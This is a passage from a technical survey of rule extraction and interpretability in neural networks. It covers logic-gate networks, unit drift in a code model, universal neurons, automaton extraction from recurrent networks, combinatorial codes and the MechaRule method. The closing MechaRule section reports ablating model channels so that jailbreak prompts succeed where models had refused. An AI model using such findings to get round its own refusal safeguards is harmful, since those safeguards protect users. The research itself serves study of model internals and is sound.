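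Ghoukasian and Kratsios warn that unrestricted fine-tuning may destroy the exact match. For example, if further training moves the bias of an AND unit only slightly, from −1 to −0.9, the unit outputs 0.1 instead of 0 when one input is true, and 1.1 instead of 1 when both are. The next gate is not guaranteed to work correctly on these values.

The researchers tested the method on random functions in which only some inputs mattered. For comparison, they trained ordinary ReLU networks with the same depth and hidden-layer widths. The table shows the average accuracy over 20 runs for five of their eleven set-ups, all with eight relevant inputs.

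| Inputs | Examples | Inputs allowed per stage | Certified network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 500 | 6 | 69.1% | 62.5% |
| 15 | 1,000 | 8 | 99.3% | 72.7% |
| 15 | 4,000 | 6 | 83.8% | 100% |
| 23 | 4,000 | 6 | 60.7% | 93.2% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 (all) | 6 | 91.8% | 100% |

The certified network did better when examples were scarce, especially when a single stage could include all eight relevant inputs. With more data, the trained network usually did better. In the last set-up, both methods were given the complete truth table, so missing data cannot explain the certified network's errors. The likely cause is the limit of six inputs per stage.

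The gates themselves did not cause the problem, since they could exactly reproduce a formula that was 100% accurate on the task with 15 inputs and 4,000 examples. ESPRESSO produced that formula when run once on all the inputs. But running ESPRESSO on all the inputs scales badly. It took almost ten minutes with 23 inputs, compared with about one second for MACCHIATO, and did not finish within three hours on the complete table for 20 inputs.

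### Logic-gate networks: choose a gate during training

Differentiable logic-gate networks, which Petersen, Borgelt and colleagues introduced in 2022, consist entirely of gates, usually with two inputs each. There are 16 possible two-input gates, including "and", "or", XOR and the constants 0 and 1. Training determines which one each unit becomes.

A gate has no gradual settings for training to adjust, so the method replaces it with a smooth formula that gives the same answers for 0s and 1s. "And" becomes xy, "or" becomes x + y − xy, and XOR becomes x + y − 2xy. Each unit has 16 adjustable scores, one for each gate, which a softmax turns into shares that add up to 1. During training, the unit outputs a mixture of all 16 formulas, weighted by their shares. Afterwards, the designer keeps only the gate with the largest share.

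This last step makes the unit exact but can change its output. Suppose a unit ends training with shares of 0.6 for "and" and 0.4 for "or". If x is 1 and y is 0, the mixture gives 0.4, while the final "and" gate gives 0. The closer the largest share is to 1, the smaller the change. The final circuit's accuracy may differ from the smooth network's, so it needs to be tested separately.

Training larger gates this way quickly takes too much computation, because a unit with n inputs has 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible gates. That is 65,536 for four inputs and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for six. *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Eren, Ezquerro and Özdenizci, 2026) uses a related design that replaces each gate with a look-up table, which stores one output for every combination of inputs. The table can represent any gate with the same number of inputs, but needs only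 16 entries for four inputs and 64 for six.

Eren and colleagues applied this design to visual puzzles and report competitive results with up to 52% fewer trainable parameters than other methods. They note that earlier networks of this kind had mostly handled small image-classification tasks on devices with tight time or energy limits. They list generalization, size and speed as the benefits of their own design.

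A whole network can be hard to read even when the function of each table or gate is easy to look up. In a circuit of two-input gates ten layers deep, the formula for one output can contain as many as 1,024 references to the inputs. In the network of Eren and colleagues, the final score is the number of tables that output 1, so explaining it means explaining many formulas at once.

The tables' inputs are also hard to interpret. A separate network first finds the objects in an image and describes each with a list of numbers. A "thermometer" code then turns each number into bits that record which thresholds it exceeds. With thresholds of 1, 2 and 3, for example, 2.4 becomes 1, 1, 0. A table can therefore contain an exact rule about whether a learned feature exceeds its second threshold, but the reader doesn't know what that feature represents.

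### Exact gates that mean nothing to a reader

A formula can match a unit exactly without helping people understand it. Understanding also depends on what the formula's inputs mean, how long it is, and whether it describes anything a person would recognise. In the tests of certified ReLU networks, the experimenters chose the correct answer for each combination of relevant inputs at random, so even a perfect circuit would describe a list of random answers. These tests can measure accuracy, but not whether people would understand the circuits.

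The TELL paper argues that people learn to reason with logical statements from an early age, so explanations in that form should feel intuitive. This is plausible for "x₁ or (x₂ and x₃)" if the reader knows what the three inputs are, but less convincing for a rule with thousands of alternatives or unnamed inputs.

Ghoukasian and Kratsios make a more specific case for their choice of gates. They cite psychological research on "and" as a basic operation in everyday reasoning, and note that "coffee or tea?" normally means one or the other, which is XOR. They leave out majority gates because English has no simple connective for them and people check statements with "more than half" more slowly and less accurately than statements with "all" or "some". But leaving out a gate can make formulas longer. Written as a list of "and" rules, for example, "at least 7 of 13" has 1,716 entries.

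They also answer the objection that a single unit may have no meaning. Their certificate covers small groups of units, where each group computes a known gate, and they do not claim that every unit can be interpreted separately. That answer is reasonable for a gate such as "or", which they build from two ReLUs, but it doesn't help a reader understand a long circuit. In a network with 20 stages, XOR combines all 20 formulas, so a change in any one of them reverses the final answer.

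Of the four designs, RULES has the strongest case for being readable, because its conditions refer to named events and periods, such as buying a processor 2–21 days ago. Bauerschmidt and colleagues support their claim of readability with two indirect measures: the number and length of the rules, and their own examination of examples. A customer's recent purchase of a computer case can change the prediction from a power supply to a motherboard, and a reader who sees only the short written version of rule 2 would not expect that.

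## Do units keep the same role through training, across reruns and over time?

A unit designed as a gate keeps its function as long as its weights stay the same. Units in ordinary networks get their roles from training, and more training can change those roles. Sutton predicted such changes from the form of the learning rule. Researchers can now test the prediction because some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved at intervals during training.

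### Tracking Python constructs through one training run

In *Representational drift in a code model*, Wilam (2026) followed the hidden units of OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for program code, across 35 training checkpoints. The model predicts the next token, which is a word, part of a word or a symbol. The first checkpoint came after 4.19 billion tokens of training text and the last after 2.03 trillion.

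The study covers 169 Python constructs, each a piece of grammar or a built-in name, such as the keyword "for" or the function "len". Wilam generated two sets of prompts for each construct. In the first set, the token has its grammatical role, as when "for" starts a loop. In the second, the same token appears in a comment, a string or a name. The difference between a unit's average activity on the two sets shows how strongly it responds to the construct, beyond its response to the word itself. Wilam scaled this difference by the unit's ordinary spread of activity, ranked all 147,456 units by the result, and called the top 5% (7,373 units) the construct's carriers.

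The ranking depends partly on the choice of prompts. To measure this noise, Wilam generated the prompts twice, with the same core code but different surroundings. At any one trained checkpoint, the two carrier sets overlapped by about 84%, compared with the 5% expected for two random sets of this size. The remaining 16% looks like turnover even though the network hasn't changed, so Wilam subtracts it when comparing checkpoints.

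### Stable behaviour, changing carriers

Wilam could measure behaviour only for the 16 constructs whose grammar largely fixes a later token. For example, Python requires a colon after "for x in y". The measure is the loss in nats, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token.

Wilam tracked the loss for these constructs in 24 series, and it stopped falling early in training. During the first 4% of training, up to 84 billion tokens, the loss fell in 15 series, stayed flat in six and rose in three. Over the remaining 96%, it stayed flat in 20 and rose in four.

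Wilam then zeroed the activity of a construct's current carriers and compared the rise in loss with the rise from zeroing random sets of the same size. The last column of the table converts the median difference into a drop in the probability of the correct token.

| Tokens seen | Extra loss, in nats (95% interval) | Constructs with a positive effect | Drop in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.19 billion | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.14) | 12 of 16 | 6% |
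| 84 billion | 0.25 (0.03 to 0.66) | 14 of 16 | 22% |
| 2.03 trillion | 0.40 (0.10 to 0.70) | 14 of 16 | 33% |

Wilam concludes that the model depends more and more on its current carriers. The evidence is better for the first increase than for the second. Removing the carriers did more damage than removing any of 320 random sets for two constructs at the first checkpoint, and for eight at both later ones. The last two intervals also overlap almost completely.

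Membership of the carrier sets did not settle for any of the 169 constructs. At 84 billion tokens, another 20,000 to 30,000 training steps (about 4.19 million tokens each) replaced 40% of a typical set, beyond the 16% that is noise. By the end of training, the same number of steps still replaced 30%.

Only 14% of the carriers at 84 billion tokens were still carriers at the end of training. Wilam found that removing this old set from the final model raised the loss by 0.14 nats more than removing random sets did, but the interval runs from −0.01 to 0.42, so the old set may matter no more than a random one. Although the carriers changed, a linear classifier could still tell from the units' activities whether a construct was present, with median accuracy of at least 99.8% at each of three trained checkpoints.

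Units left a set about 18 million times between neighbouring checkpoints, and 57% of the time they returned to it at a later checkpoint, compared with 17% for other units outside the set at the same time. Half of the absences lasted at most 10,000 steps. Wilam infers that each construct has a lasting pool of suitable units, from which training keeps drawing a different sample. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because about a third of departed units still ranked in the top 10%, while the other units could be far from the cut-off. But in 92.5% of departures, the unit's response fell by more than the noise, and these units came back at a similar rate relative to the comparison group, so small random movements across the cut-off do not explain the returns.

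### How reliable is the result?

In the written plan for the study, Wilam assumed that most carrier sets would settle. The original test marked about a dozen constructs as settling, all near the end of training, where the checkpoints are closer together and so look more alike. Wilam corrected the test after seeing the data, and the corrected test marked no constructs as settled.

To check whether the corrected test was too strict, Wilam added artificial settling to the real measurements. The test detected sudden settling in at least 99.1% of cases at every date tried, from 84 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens. It detected gradual settling up to 500 billion tokens but missed it completely at 1 trillion and later. One version of the test also returned no result for 159 constructs, because it cannot confirm a date in the last two checkpoints. The 30% turnover at the end is therefore more direct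 evidence of continuing change than the count of zero settled constructs.

The study has one author and covers one model, one training run and one learning-rate schedule. The prompts are synthetic Python, and the findings on behaviour and dependence are based on 16 constructs.

The definition of a carrier matters most for reading rules, because a carrier is a unit that responds unusually strongly to a construct and need not have a symbolic identity. With 169 sets of 7,373 carriers, the average unit belongs to more than eight sets, so most carriers are probably polysemantic. A unit can also leave a set while still responding to the construct, because other units have come to respond more strongly. Wilam's results show that a ranking of units goes out of date, but not how often a unit with one clear condition loses that condition.

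### Possible causes

Wilam considers five explanations for the drift and finds most support for equivalent implementations, the idea that many sets of units can do the same job and that training moves the network among them. This would explain why the behaviour stays the same, why old carriers lose their importance and why units that left the set later return to it. Duplicate units are a simple example, because the network can split their total outgoing weight between them in any proportion without changing its output.

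Random movement along these harmless directions does not fully explain the change. Theory for a small two-layer network predicts that this movement keeps a steady pace when the learning rate is constant, and is slower for inputs that occur often. In OpenCoder, the change kept slowing, and the carriers of common constructs changed as fast as those of rare ones. Wilam also measured how far the weights in one layer moved over 20,000 to 30,000 steps. They moved 65% as far as they would have in a free random walk early in training, but only 30% as far late in training, which suggests that something increasingly confines them.

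These explanations are post hoc, and Wilam proposes to test them by training the same model twice on the same text, once with a constant learning rate and once with a falling one. OpenCoder's developers lowered the rate in a side branch of the training run, and carrier change slowed for all 169 constructs. But they changed the mix of training data at the same time, so either change could have caused the slowdown.

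### Units that recur in separate training runs

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for units that reappear when training starts again from different random weights. They compared five copies of GPT-2, an early language model, at each of two sizes. A unit's position in its layer is arbitrary in each run, so they compared each unit's activity on 100 million tokens with that of every unit in the other four copies and kept the best match from each copy.

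With so many candidates, some matches will look good by chance. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the search with random mixtures of each layer's units and subtracted the resulting correlation. For example, if a unit's best matches have an average correlation of 0.75 and the best random mixtures reach 0.20, its excess correlation is 0.55. They call a unit universal if its excess correlation exceeds 0.5, a threshold they admit has no principled basis.

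In the medium-sized GPT-2, only 1,253 of 98,304 units, or about 1.3%, were universal. The share was 4.2% in the small version and 1.3% in Pythia-160M, another language model. But these units were often easy to interpret. Some respond to one word or letter, others to a comma in the previous position, to plurals or to medical text. Eighteen of the 26 letters had at least one universal unit. The researchers still conclude that single units are the wrong level of analysis for most of what a network does.

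A high correlation does not prove that two units have the same condition. Gurnee and colleagues found many near-duplicate units within a single network, and suggest that some of them may respond to the same common features but different rare ones. The same could be true of matches between networks, because rare features contribute little to a correlation over 100 million tokens.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, examined five copies of the small GPT-2 at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps. The share of universal units rose from 4.7% to 5.6% and then 5.7%. More than 80% of the units that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one, and in layers 10 and 11 more than 90% were.

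The persistence figure is limited evidence of stability because a unit counts as persistent if it has a close match in another network at both checkpoints. Nandan and colleagues do not report whether the match is the same unit both times or whether the condition stayed the same. A unit could match a comma detector at 100,000 steps and a plural detector at 200,000, and still count as persistent. Such a complete change may be rare, but the figure does not rule it out.

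Nandan and colleagues also tested how much the model's predictions depend on universal units. Setting all of these units to zero changed the predictions substantially, while setting all the other units to zero reportedly changed them very little. The second result is surprising because the other units make up about 95% of units, and it needs replication before anyone relies on it.

### Features that consolidate

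Other evidence for persistence concerns patterns across many units. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) used a crosscoder, a separate network that learns one shared list of features for several checkpoints. Each feature stands for a pattern of activity in a layer. The pattern can involve different units at different checkpoints, so a feature can persist while the units behind it change.

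The researchers applied this to subject-verb agreement, as in "the dogs bark". For each checkpoint, they estimated how much worse the model would be at choosing the correct verb form without a given feature. They divided each checkpoint's effect by the total for all three checkpoints. The table shows three features of Pythia-1B, a language model that already chose the right form over 90% of the time after 4 billion tokens of training.

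| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word ending "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The most important features were mainly those shared by the second and third checkpoints, which fits the model's steady accuracy. But many features mattered at only one of the two, and the preposition feature gained nearly all its importance after accuracy had levelled off. Early features often responded to particular pieces of words, while later ones covered broader grammatical categories. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, features shared by several languages replaced features for single languages.

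These results depend on the crosscoder and on people's descriptions of its features. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions are partly subjective and that their gradient-based estimates of importance do not strictly guarantee a causal effect.

### How the results fit together

In section 8 of the paper, Wilam argues that the findings on drift and persistence are compatible because the studies followed different units at different intervals. Gurnee and colleagues and Nandan and colleagues selected a few units because they had matches in other networks, and Nandan and colleagues compared checkpoints 100,000 steps apart. Wilam followed a large set of carriers for each construct at intervals as short as 1,000 steps. Most units could drift even if most universal ones persist. In a group of 1,000 units, about 47 would be universal after 100,000 steps, and at least 38 of those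 would probably still be universal later. The other 953 could change freely without affecting the persistence figure.

Wilam reports a similar result for crosscoder features, where the information needed for a task consolidates while the units that carry it keep changing. This agrees with the earlier result that the linear classifier could still detect the constructs after most of the units carrying them had changed.

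The size of the group also seems to affect its stability. Wilam cites work by Yao and colleagues on subject-verb agreement in Pythia, where the number of important units fell from 555 to a few dozen, most of which then stayed important. Wang and colleagues ranked units in a larger model by their importance for particular facts, and found that the top 1% overlapped by no more than 10.2% between checkpoints tens of thousands of steps apart. Selecting units by their effect is therefore not enough to make a group stable.

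Wilam's account is plausible, but nobody has tested it on a single network. A test would require several training runs of the same model, with closely spaced checkpoints, to check whether universal units stay in their carrier sets longer than other units.

### Recurrent networks and finite automata

In a recurrent network, units also have to keep their roles from one time step to the next. Such a network reads a sequence one symbol at a time, and at each step its hidden units receive the new symbol and their own previous activities. Their combined activities at one moment form the hidden state. If the units keep their roles, a given hidden state means the same thing after five symbols as after fifty.

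A finite automaton provides a clear standard for this. It has a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state for each pair of state and symbol. It accepts a sequence if it is in an accepting state after the last symbol. The automaton below accepts strings with an even number of a's and an even number of b's, the fifth of seven standard test problems called the Tomita grammars. It starts in state 1, the only accepting state.

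| State | Meaning | Next state after "a" | Next state after "b" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Even a's, even b's | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | Odd a's, even b's | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | Even a's, odd b's | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | Odd a's, odd b's | 3 | 2 |

The string "abba" takes the automaton through states 2, 4, 2 and 1, so the automaton accepts it. State 2 means the same thing both times, whatever came before.

To extract an automaton by clustering, researchers run many strings through a trained network and record the hidden state after every symbol. They use a standard program to group similar hidden states, and each group becomes a state of the automaton. The recorded moves between groups become its transition table. Finally, they merge states that would give the same outputs for any further input. Because each automaton state corresponds to a group of hidden states, no single unit needs a meaning of its own.

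An alternative is L*, an algorithm that builds an automaton by testing whether the network accepts particular strings. It revises the automaton whenever it finds a string that the automaton and the network classify differently.

### Which networks gave stable automata?

Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network*, compared clustering with L*. According to the abstract, they extracted 21,600 automata from 3,600 networks, 18,000 by clustering and 3,600 with L*, though parts of the main text give 3,200 networks and 16,000 clustered automata. They trained each type of network from ten random starts and measured stability as the standard deviation of accuracy across those runs.

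The networks used four kinds of recurrent cell. LSTM and GRU are common designs with internal gates that control what the network remembers. The O2RNN multiplies every input by every previous activity:

hᵢ(t + 1) = s( [sum over j and k of Wᵢⱼₖ xⱼ(t) hₖ(t)] + bᵢ )

Here hₖ is the activity of hidden unit k, xⱼ is input j, and s is the logistic function. If each symbol switches on exactly one input, the network has a separate set of weights for each symbol, much as the automaton's table has a separate column for each. Earlier theoretical work showed that an O2RNN with n + 1 units can simulate any automaton with n states. The fourth cell, MIRNN, approximates the O2RNN with less computation.

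The O2RNN was the most stable overall. On the sixth Tomita grammar, which requires the numbers of a's and b's to leave the same remainder when divided by 3, the O2RNN's accuracy did not vary between runs. The standard deviation was 15.8 percentage points for LSTM, 23.9 for GRU and 26.4 for MIRNN. MIRNN uses a rough version of the O2RNN's multiplication, which is evidently not enough to make accuracy stable.

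When networks were fully trained on the Tomita grammars, clustering and L* extracted automata that were similar in accuracy but very different in size. The grammar that requires even numbers of both a's and b's needs only four states, but L* produced automata with more than 200 states from some LSTM, GRU and O2RNN networks, while clustering usually produced fewer than ten. The methods differed more when the researchers stopped training early, at about 85% accuracy. L* then failed to extract a valid automaton from LSTM and GRU networks on two of the grammars, while clustering remained fairly stable.

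The researchers also used Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets of several kinds. No finite automaton can handle unlimited nesting, so an extracted automaton can only approximate the rule. The GRU networks were the most accurate, but clustering extracted better automata from the O2RNNs. With L*, the accuracy of automata extracted from GRUs and MIRNNs often varied by 16 to 22 percentage points across runs, compared with 0.5 to 3 points for O2RNNs with either L* or clustering.

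Dave and colleagues tested whether the extracted automata were equally accurate in every run, not whether they matched the networks. For each network, they made five clustered automata and kept the one that performed best on a separate set of strings. This favours automata that describe the language well, even if the network works differently.

### Kolen's objection

Kolen questioned the whole approach three decades earlier in *Fool's Gold*, arguing that clustering hidden states can produce an automaton even when the network does not work like one. Two hidden states count as the same automaton state only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input, but clustering groups them by how close they are now.

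Close states can have very different futures. One of Kolen's examples is a system that doubles a number at each step and drops the whole-number part. It outputs A if the number is below one-third, B if it is between one-third and two-thirds, and C if it is higher. Suppose one run starts at 0.10 and another at 0.11:

| Step | First run | Output | Second run | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | A | 0.11 | A |
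| 1 | 0.20 | A | 0.22 | A |
| 2 | 0.40 | B | 0.44 | B |
| 3 | 0.80 | C | 0.88 | C |
| 4 | 0.60 | B | 0.76 | C |

A clustering program would almost certainly put the two starting points in one group, but their outputs differ after four steps. Using smaller groups only delays the problem, because the gap between the points doubles at each step. Kolen shows the same effect in a recurrent network with three hidden units. A thousand hidden states that started within 0.01 of a central point gave different outputs by the seventh step, and by the fiftieth they had spread through the whole region the network can reach.

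Kolen also argues that the extracted machine depends on how the observer groups the states. For example, an observer might check the position of a dot on a spinning wheel at regular intervals, writing "r" when it is on the right and "l" when it is on the left. Each turn gives a run of r's followed by a run of l's of nearly equal length. To recognise these patterns for wheels of every speed, a machine must be able to compare two counts of any size, which no finite automaton can do. If the observer adds a third region, c, the machine must compare three counts, which requires a still more powerful type of machine, even though the wheels are the same. *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems*, which Kolen wrote with Pollack, concludes that neither the number of states nor the type of machine is an objective property of a physical system.

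The wheel example is weaker than it looks as an argument about a single trained network, because the unlimited counts come from a collection of wheels with different speeds. One wheel at a fixed speed produces at most three patterns in the two-region version. A trained network's output also limits the choice of groups, because a good grouping has to predict that output. The argument from diverging states is harder to answer because it applies to one network and does not depend on an arbitrary choice of regions.

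Later work suggests that the problem is real but avoidable for some tasks. In *Representation Beyond Finite States*, Wiles, Blair and Bodén accept that recurrent networks can reliably represent an automaton's states as regions, but show that they can also learn languages that no finite automaton can process. In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) extracted faithful automata from networks trained on all seven Tomita grammars. Dave and colleagues note, citing earlier work on the type of network that includes the O2RNN, that stability is easier to guarantee when units stay close to fully on or fully off. Towell and Shavlik assumed that units in feed-forward networks behave this way.

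Kolen also accepts that his objection doesn't matter to an engineer who only wants a working automaton and will discard the network. It applies to people who use the automaton to explain the network.

### Reusing a label

Once a network's weights are fixed, a condition that correctly describes a unit for every input stays correct, so evidence of drift during training does not undermine it. A label based on a sample of inputs can still fail on new inputs, but training drift is not the cause.

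Labels from one checkpoint are much less reliable at another. If someone had listed OpenCoder's "for" units at 84 billion tokens and used that list to edit the final model, most of those units would probably no longer have been among the strongest responders, and the edit might have done little more than a random one. Before a label is reused, it needs to be retested on the new checkpoint by checking both what activates the unit and what happens when the unit is removed. The same applies after fine-tuning, although Wilam did not measure how fast carriers change under it.

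A unit's label rarely carries over to a separate training run. The engineer first has to find a unit with matching activity in the other run, and more than 95% of units in the GPT-2 copies had no match above the threshold. When a unit does have a match, its label is a reasonable first guess for the matching unit, but the engineer should check it on rare inputs as well as common ones. A crosscoder feature can keep its label across the checkpoints used to fit the crosscoder, but the label does not identify which units to edit at each checkpoint.

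In a recurrent network, the label applies to a group of hidden states, and an engineer can test it using Kolen's definition. The engineer takes two hidden states from the group labelled "odd a's, even b's", feeds the network the same continuation from each, and compares the outputs. If the outputs ever differ, the group contains more than one state of the automaton, and the label is wrong for at least one of the two hidden states.

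## Can rules be read from networks that were not built for it?

In ordinary feed-forward networks and language models too, a symbol does not have to belong to a single unit. Of three recent methods, combinatorial interpretability finds symbols in patterns across several units, MechaRule finds them in single channels whose removal changes a model's answers, and DUNE finds them in separate parts of one unit.

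### Features as codes across several units

In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) study networks trained on Boolean functions. They sort each network's weights and biases into positive, negative and zero, and look for patterns in the signs. They do this without running any data through the network or training a second model.

A "feature" here is a condition that the network computes, such as "A and B". The feature's code is the set of hidden units that compute it. Each of these units has positive weights for both A and B and computes roughly ReLU(A + B − b) for some threshold b. One unit can belong to several codes, which makes it polysemantic.

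A small constructed network with six inputs shows how this can work. It should answer "yes" if both inputs are true in at least one of three pairs, A and B, C and D, or E and F. Each pair is a feature, and its code lists the hidden units that respond to it. "A and B" has the code {1, 2}, "C and D" has {2, 3}, and "E and F" has {1, 3}. Each hidden unit has a weight of 1 on the inputs of its two features and a bias of −1, so unit 2 computes ReLU(A + B + C + D − 1). The output unit adds up the three activities and answers "yes" if the total is above 1.5.

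| True inputs | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total | Network's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| C, D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| E, F | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| A, C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No | No |
| A, C, E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Yes | No |

Unit 2 is equally active for "A and B", "C and D" and the unrelated pair A and C. The three units together distinguish these cases, because a real feature activates two units and an unrelated pair activates only one.

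The last row shows how codes can interfere. One input from each feature is enough to activate all three units, and the network gives a wrong answer. A fourth unit could partly correct this, with weights of 1 on A, C and E, weights of −1 on B, D and F, no bias, and an outgoing weight of −1. It would reduce the total for A, C and E to 0 and leave the first three rows unchanged, but B, D and F would still give a total of 3. Adler and colleagues call such a unit a negative witness, because its activity is evidence for "no".

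### Codes in trained networks

Adler and colleagues found similar codes in networks trained by ordinary gradient descent. One network had 16 inputs and 16 hidden units. Its target formula joined eight pairs of inputs, such as "x₃ and x₁₁", with "or". The researchers arranged the weights in a grid with a column for each input and a row for each hidden unit. They put paired inputs side by side and kept only the units with positive outgoing weights. The two columns in each pair then looked almost identical.

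The code for "x₃ and x₁₁" consisted of units 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. Unit 4 also belonged to the codes of three other features, including "x₀ and x₄". The unrelated inputs x₃ and x₄ therefore activated unit 4 too, but they had only units 0 and 4 in common. A negative witness, unit 3, offset the signal from these two units. It had positive weights on both x₃ and x₄ but weights of opposite sign on x₃ and x₁₁, so "x₃ and x₁₁" hardly activated it.

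This network had twice as many hidden units as features, so each feature could have had its own unit. Adler and colleagues hypothesize that training is more likely to find overlapping codes because there are many more of them.

Putting the paired columns side by side requires knowing the formula in advance, so the researchers also tried to recover it from the first-layer weights alone. They took the absolute value of every weight, because the weights of paired inputs have the same sign on some units and opposite signs on negative witnesses. They then matched each column with the one it correlated with most closely. When a network had enough training data to learn its task well, this almost always recovered all the pairs. The method still assumes that the formula consists of pairs joined by "and".

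The match between two columns does not depend on how the units are numbered, because reordering the units rearranges both columns in the same way. When Adler and colleagues passed the inputs through a fixed mixing step before the first layer, the units in a code changed but the formula stayed the same. The stable symbol in these networks may therefore be the pattern of A and B sharing a code, whichever units make up that code. The researchers did not measure how closely codes match between separate training runs, so this kind of stability remains untested.

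### Where the codes run out

The same approach worked on several other small tasks. In one, the target formula was true if every pair of inputs contained at least one true input. The researchers expected the hidden units to compute "or" for each pair. Instead, the hidden units computed "both false", and the network used the equivalent rule "no pair has both inputs false". Rules based only on inputs and outputs could not have shown which form the network used.

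The largest network had 128 inputs and 128 hidden units, and learned to detect four neighbouring 1s in a string of 0s and 1s. Each possible position had a code of about 13 hidden units, and two codes shared about two units on average. Adler and colleagues tested the codes by using them to work out from the hidden activities whether a run of four was present. This method was right in over 92% of cases, compared with almost 99% for the network itself, and found the exact set of positions in 83%. The test left out the negative witnesses, so the codes describe only part of what the network computes.

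Codes take up space, and a simple count shows how much is available. Suppose a network has j hidden units, ℓ inputs and k features, each joining four inputs with "and". In the trained networks, about half the units had positive outgoing weights, and about half of their incoming weights were positive. That leaves jℓ/4 positive weights for codes. Each unit in a code uses four of them, so the average code can have about

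(jℓ/4) / (4k) = jℓ/(16k) units

With 32 hidden units, 32 inputs and 32 features, the average is two, almost exactly what the researchers measured. Networks began to make errors when the average fell below about 1.5 to 2, roughly when the number of features reached the number of hidden units. Adler and colleagues found no sign that overlap between codes caused these errors, and concluded that there was no longer room for enough coding units. The networks had no other way to compute the remaining features.

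Reading the signs would also become unreliable at this point. Any four inputs have roughly a one-in-16 chance of all having positive weights on a given unit. With 16 suitable units, a random group of four would have about one coding unit by chance, compared with two for a real feature. Thousands of the 35,960 possible groups of four would have two or more by chance, so someone who did not already know the formula could not pick out the 32 real features from the signs alone.

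Networks with several outputs reached the same limit. With 32 hidden units, a network with two outputs and 16 features in total got both outputs right in 97.3% of test cases, and one with three outputs and 24 features got all three right in 95.1%. With four outputs and 32 features, the networks were wrong about a third of the time, although traces of the codes remained.

All these networks have a single hidden layer. Reading a second layer the same way requires first working out which features the first layer passes on. Adler and colleagues show only the first step of such a procedure. If the inputs pass through a known mixing step, multiplying the first layer's weights by the mixing matrix makes the codes visible again. They leave deeper layers to future work.

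### MechaRule: removing parts of a language model

*Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich, 2026) studies much larger networks. Its method, MechaRule, finds "neurons" that affect a particular behaviour and attaches a rule to each. In the paper, a "neuron" is one of the numbers that the feed-forward part of a layer sends to the rest of the model. Each number is a weighted sum of hidden-unit activities, so "channel" is a clearer name.

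MechaRule has four stages:

1. A language model proposes yes-or-no conditions that might separate successes from failures, such as "the first number is divisible by 3". A rule learner, RuleSHAP, fits decision trees to these conditions and produces rules that predict when the model under study succeeds.
2. The program selects representative examples and uses a quick estimate of each channel's importance to draw up a list of candidates.
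3. The program removes groups of channels to find those with a large effect on the model's answers.
4. RuleSHAP runs again for each channel found, and learns a rule that predicts when removing the channel changes the answer.

The researchers remove a channel by replacing its activity with its average value while the model writes its answer. They call a channel an agonist if removing it alone changes at least 20% of the answers, either among the examples that a first-stage rule covers or among those it does not. They search separately for channels whose removal turns successes into failures and channels whose removal turns failures into successes.

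Testing every channel separately would take too long, so stage 3 starts by testing all the candidates in a layer together. If removing a group clearly changes fewer than 20% of the answers, the program discards the whole group. Otherwise it splits the group in two and tests each part. With 1,024 candidates and one agonist, an ideal search needs one test of the full group and two tests at each of ten further levels, or 21 tests instead of 1,024.

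This search works well if a strong channel's effect remains visible when the channel is removed as part of a large group. In one layer of the language model Qwen2-7B, removing a group of 475 channels left the model able to solve at most 1% of the sums it had previously answered correctly. The program traced most of this effect to a single channel, and removing that channel alone left at most 3% of the answers correct. The search can miss a channel if the rest of its group hides its effect.

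### What MechaRule found

Sovrano and colleagues tested three models on arithmetic with whole numbers up to 299 and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers that a model should refuse to give. In the table, "success" means a correct answer for arithmetic and a harmful answer for jailbreaks. A rule counts as good if its Matthews correlation on new cases is at least 0.70. The correlation is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than chance.

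| Task and model | Original success rate | Agonists | With a good rule | Successes undone | Failures turned into successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Qwen2-7B | 71.8% | 135 | 114 | 100% | 72.8% |
| Arithmetic, Qwen2-1.5B | 55.2% | 40 | 12 | 100% | 48.6% |
| Arithmetic, GPT-J-6B | 2.0% | 310 | 115 | 100% | 11.7% |
| Jailbreaks, Qwen2-7B | 9.6% | 120 | 49 | 97.6% | 28.7% |
| Jailbreaks, Qwen2-1.5B | 6.6% | 199 | 81 | 100% | 32.5% |
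| Jailbreaks, GPT-J-6B | 2.7% | 945 | 28 | 100% | 17.3% |

Of the 1,749 agonists, 399 (23%) had a good rule. The last two columns count a case if removing any one of the agonists changes the answer, so a single channel that the model needs for nearly all its arithmetic could produce most of the 100% without representing any particular condition. Most of the channels do seem specific to one task, however. In Qwen2-7B, only nine channels were agonists for both arithmetic and jailbreaks.

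The rules from stage 1 helped the search only moderately. When Sovrano and colleagues grouped examples by the model's internal activity instead, they still found 342 agonists with good rules. Even when they started from deliberately scrambled rules, they found 124.

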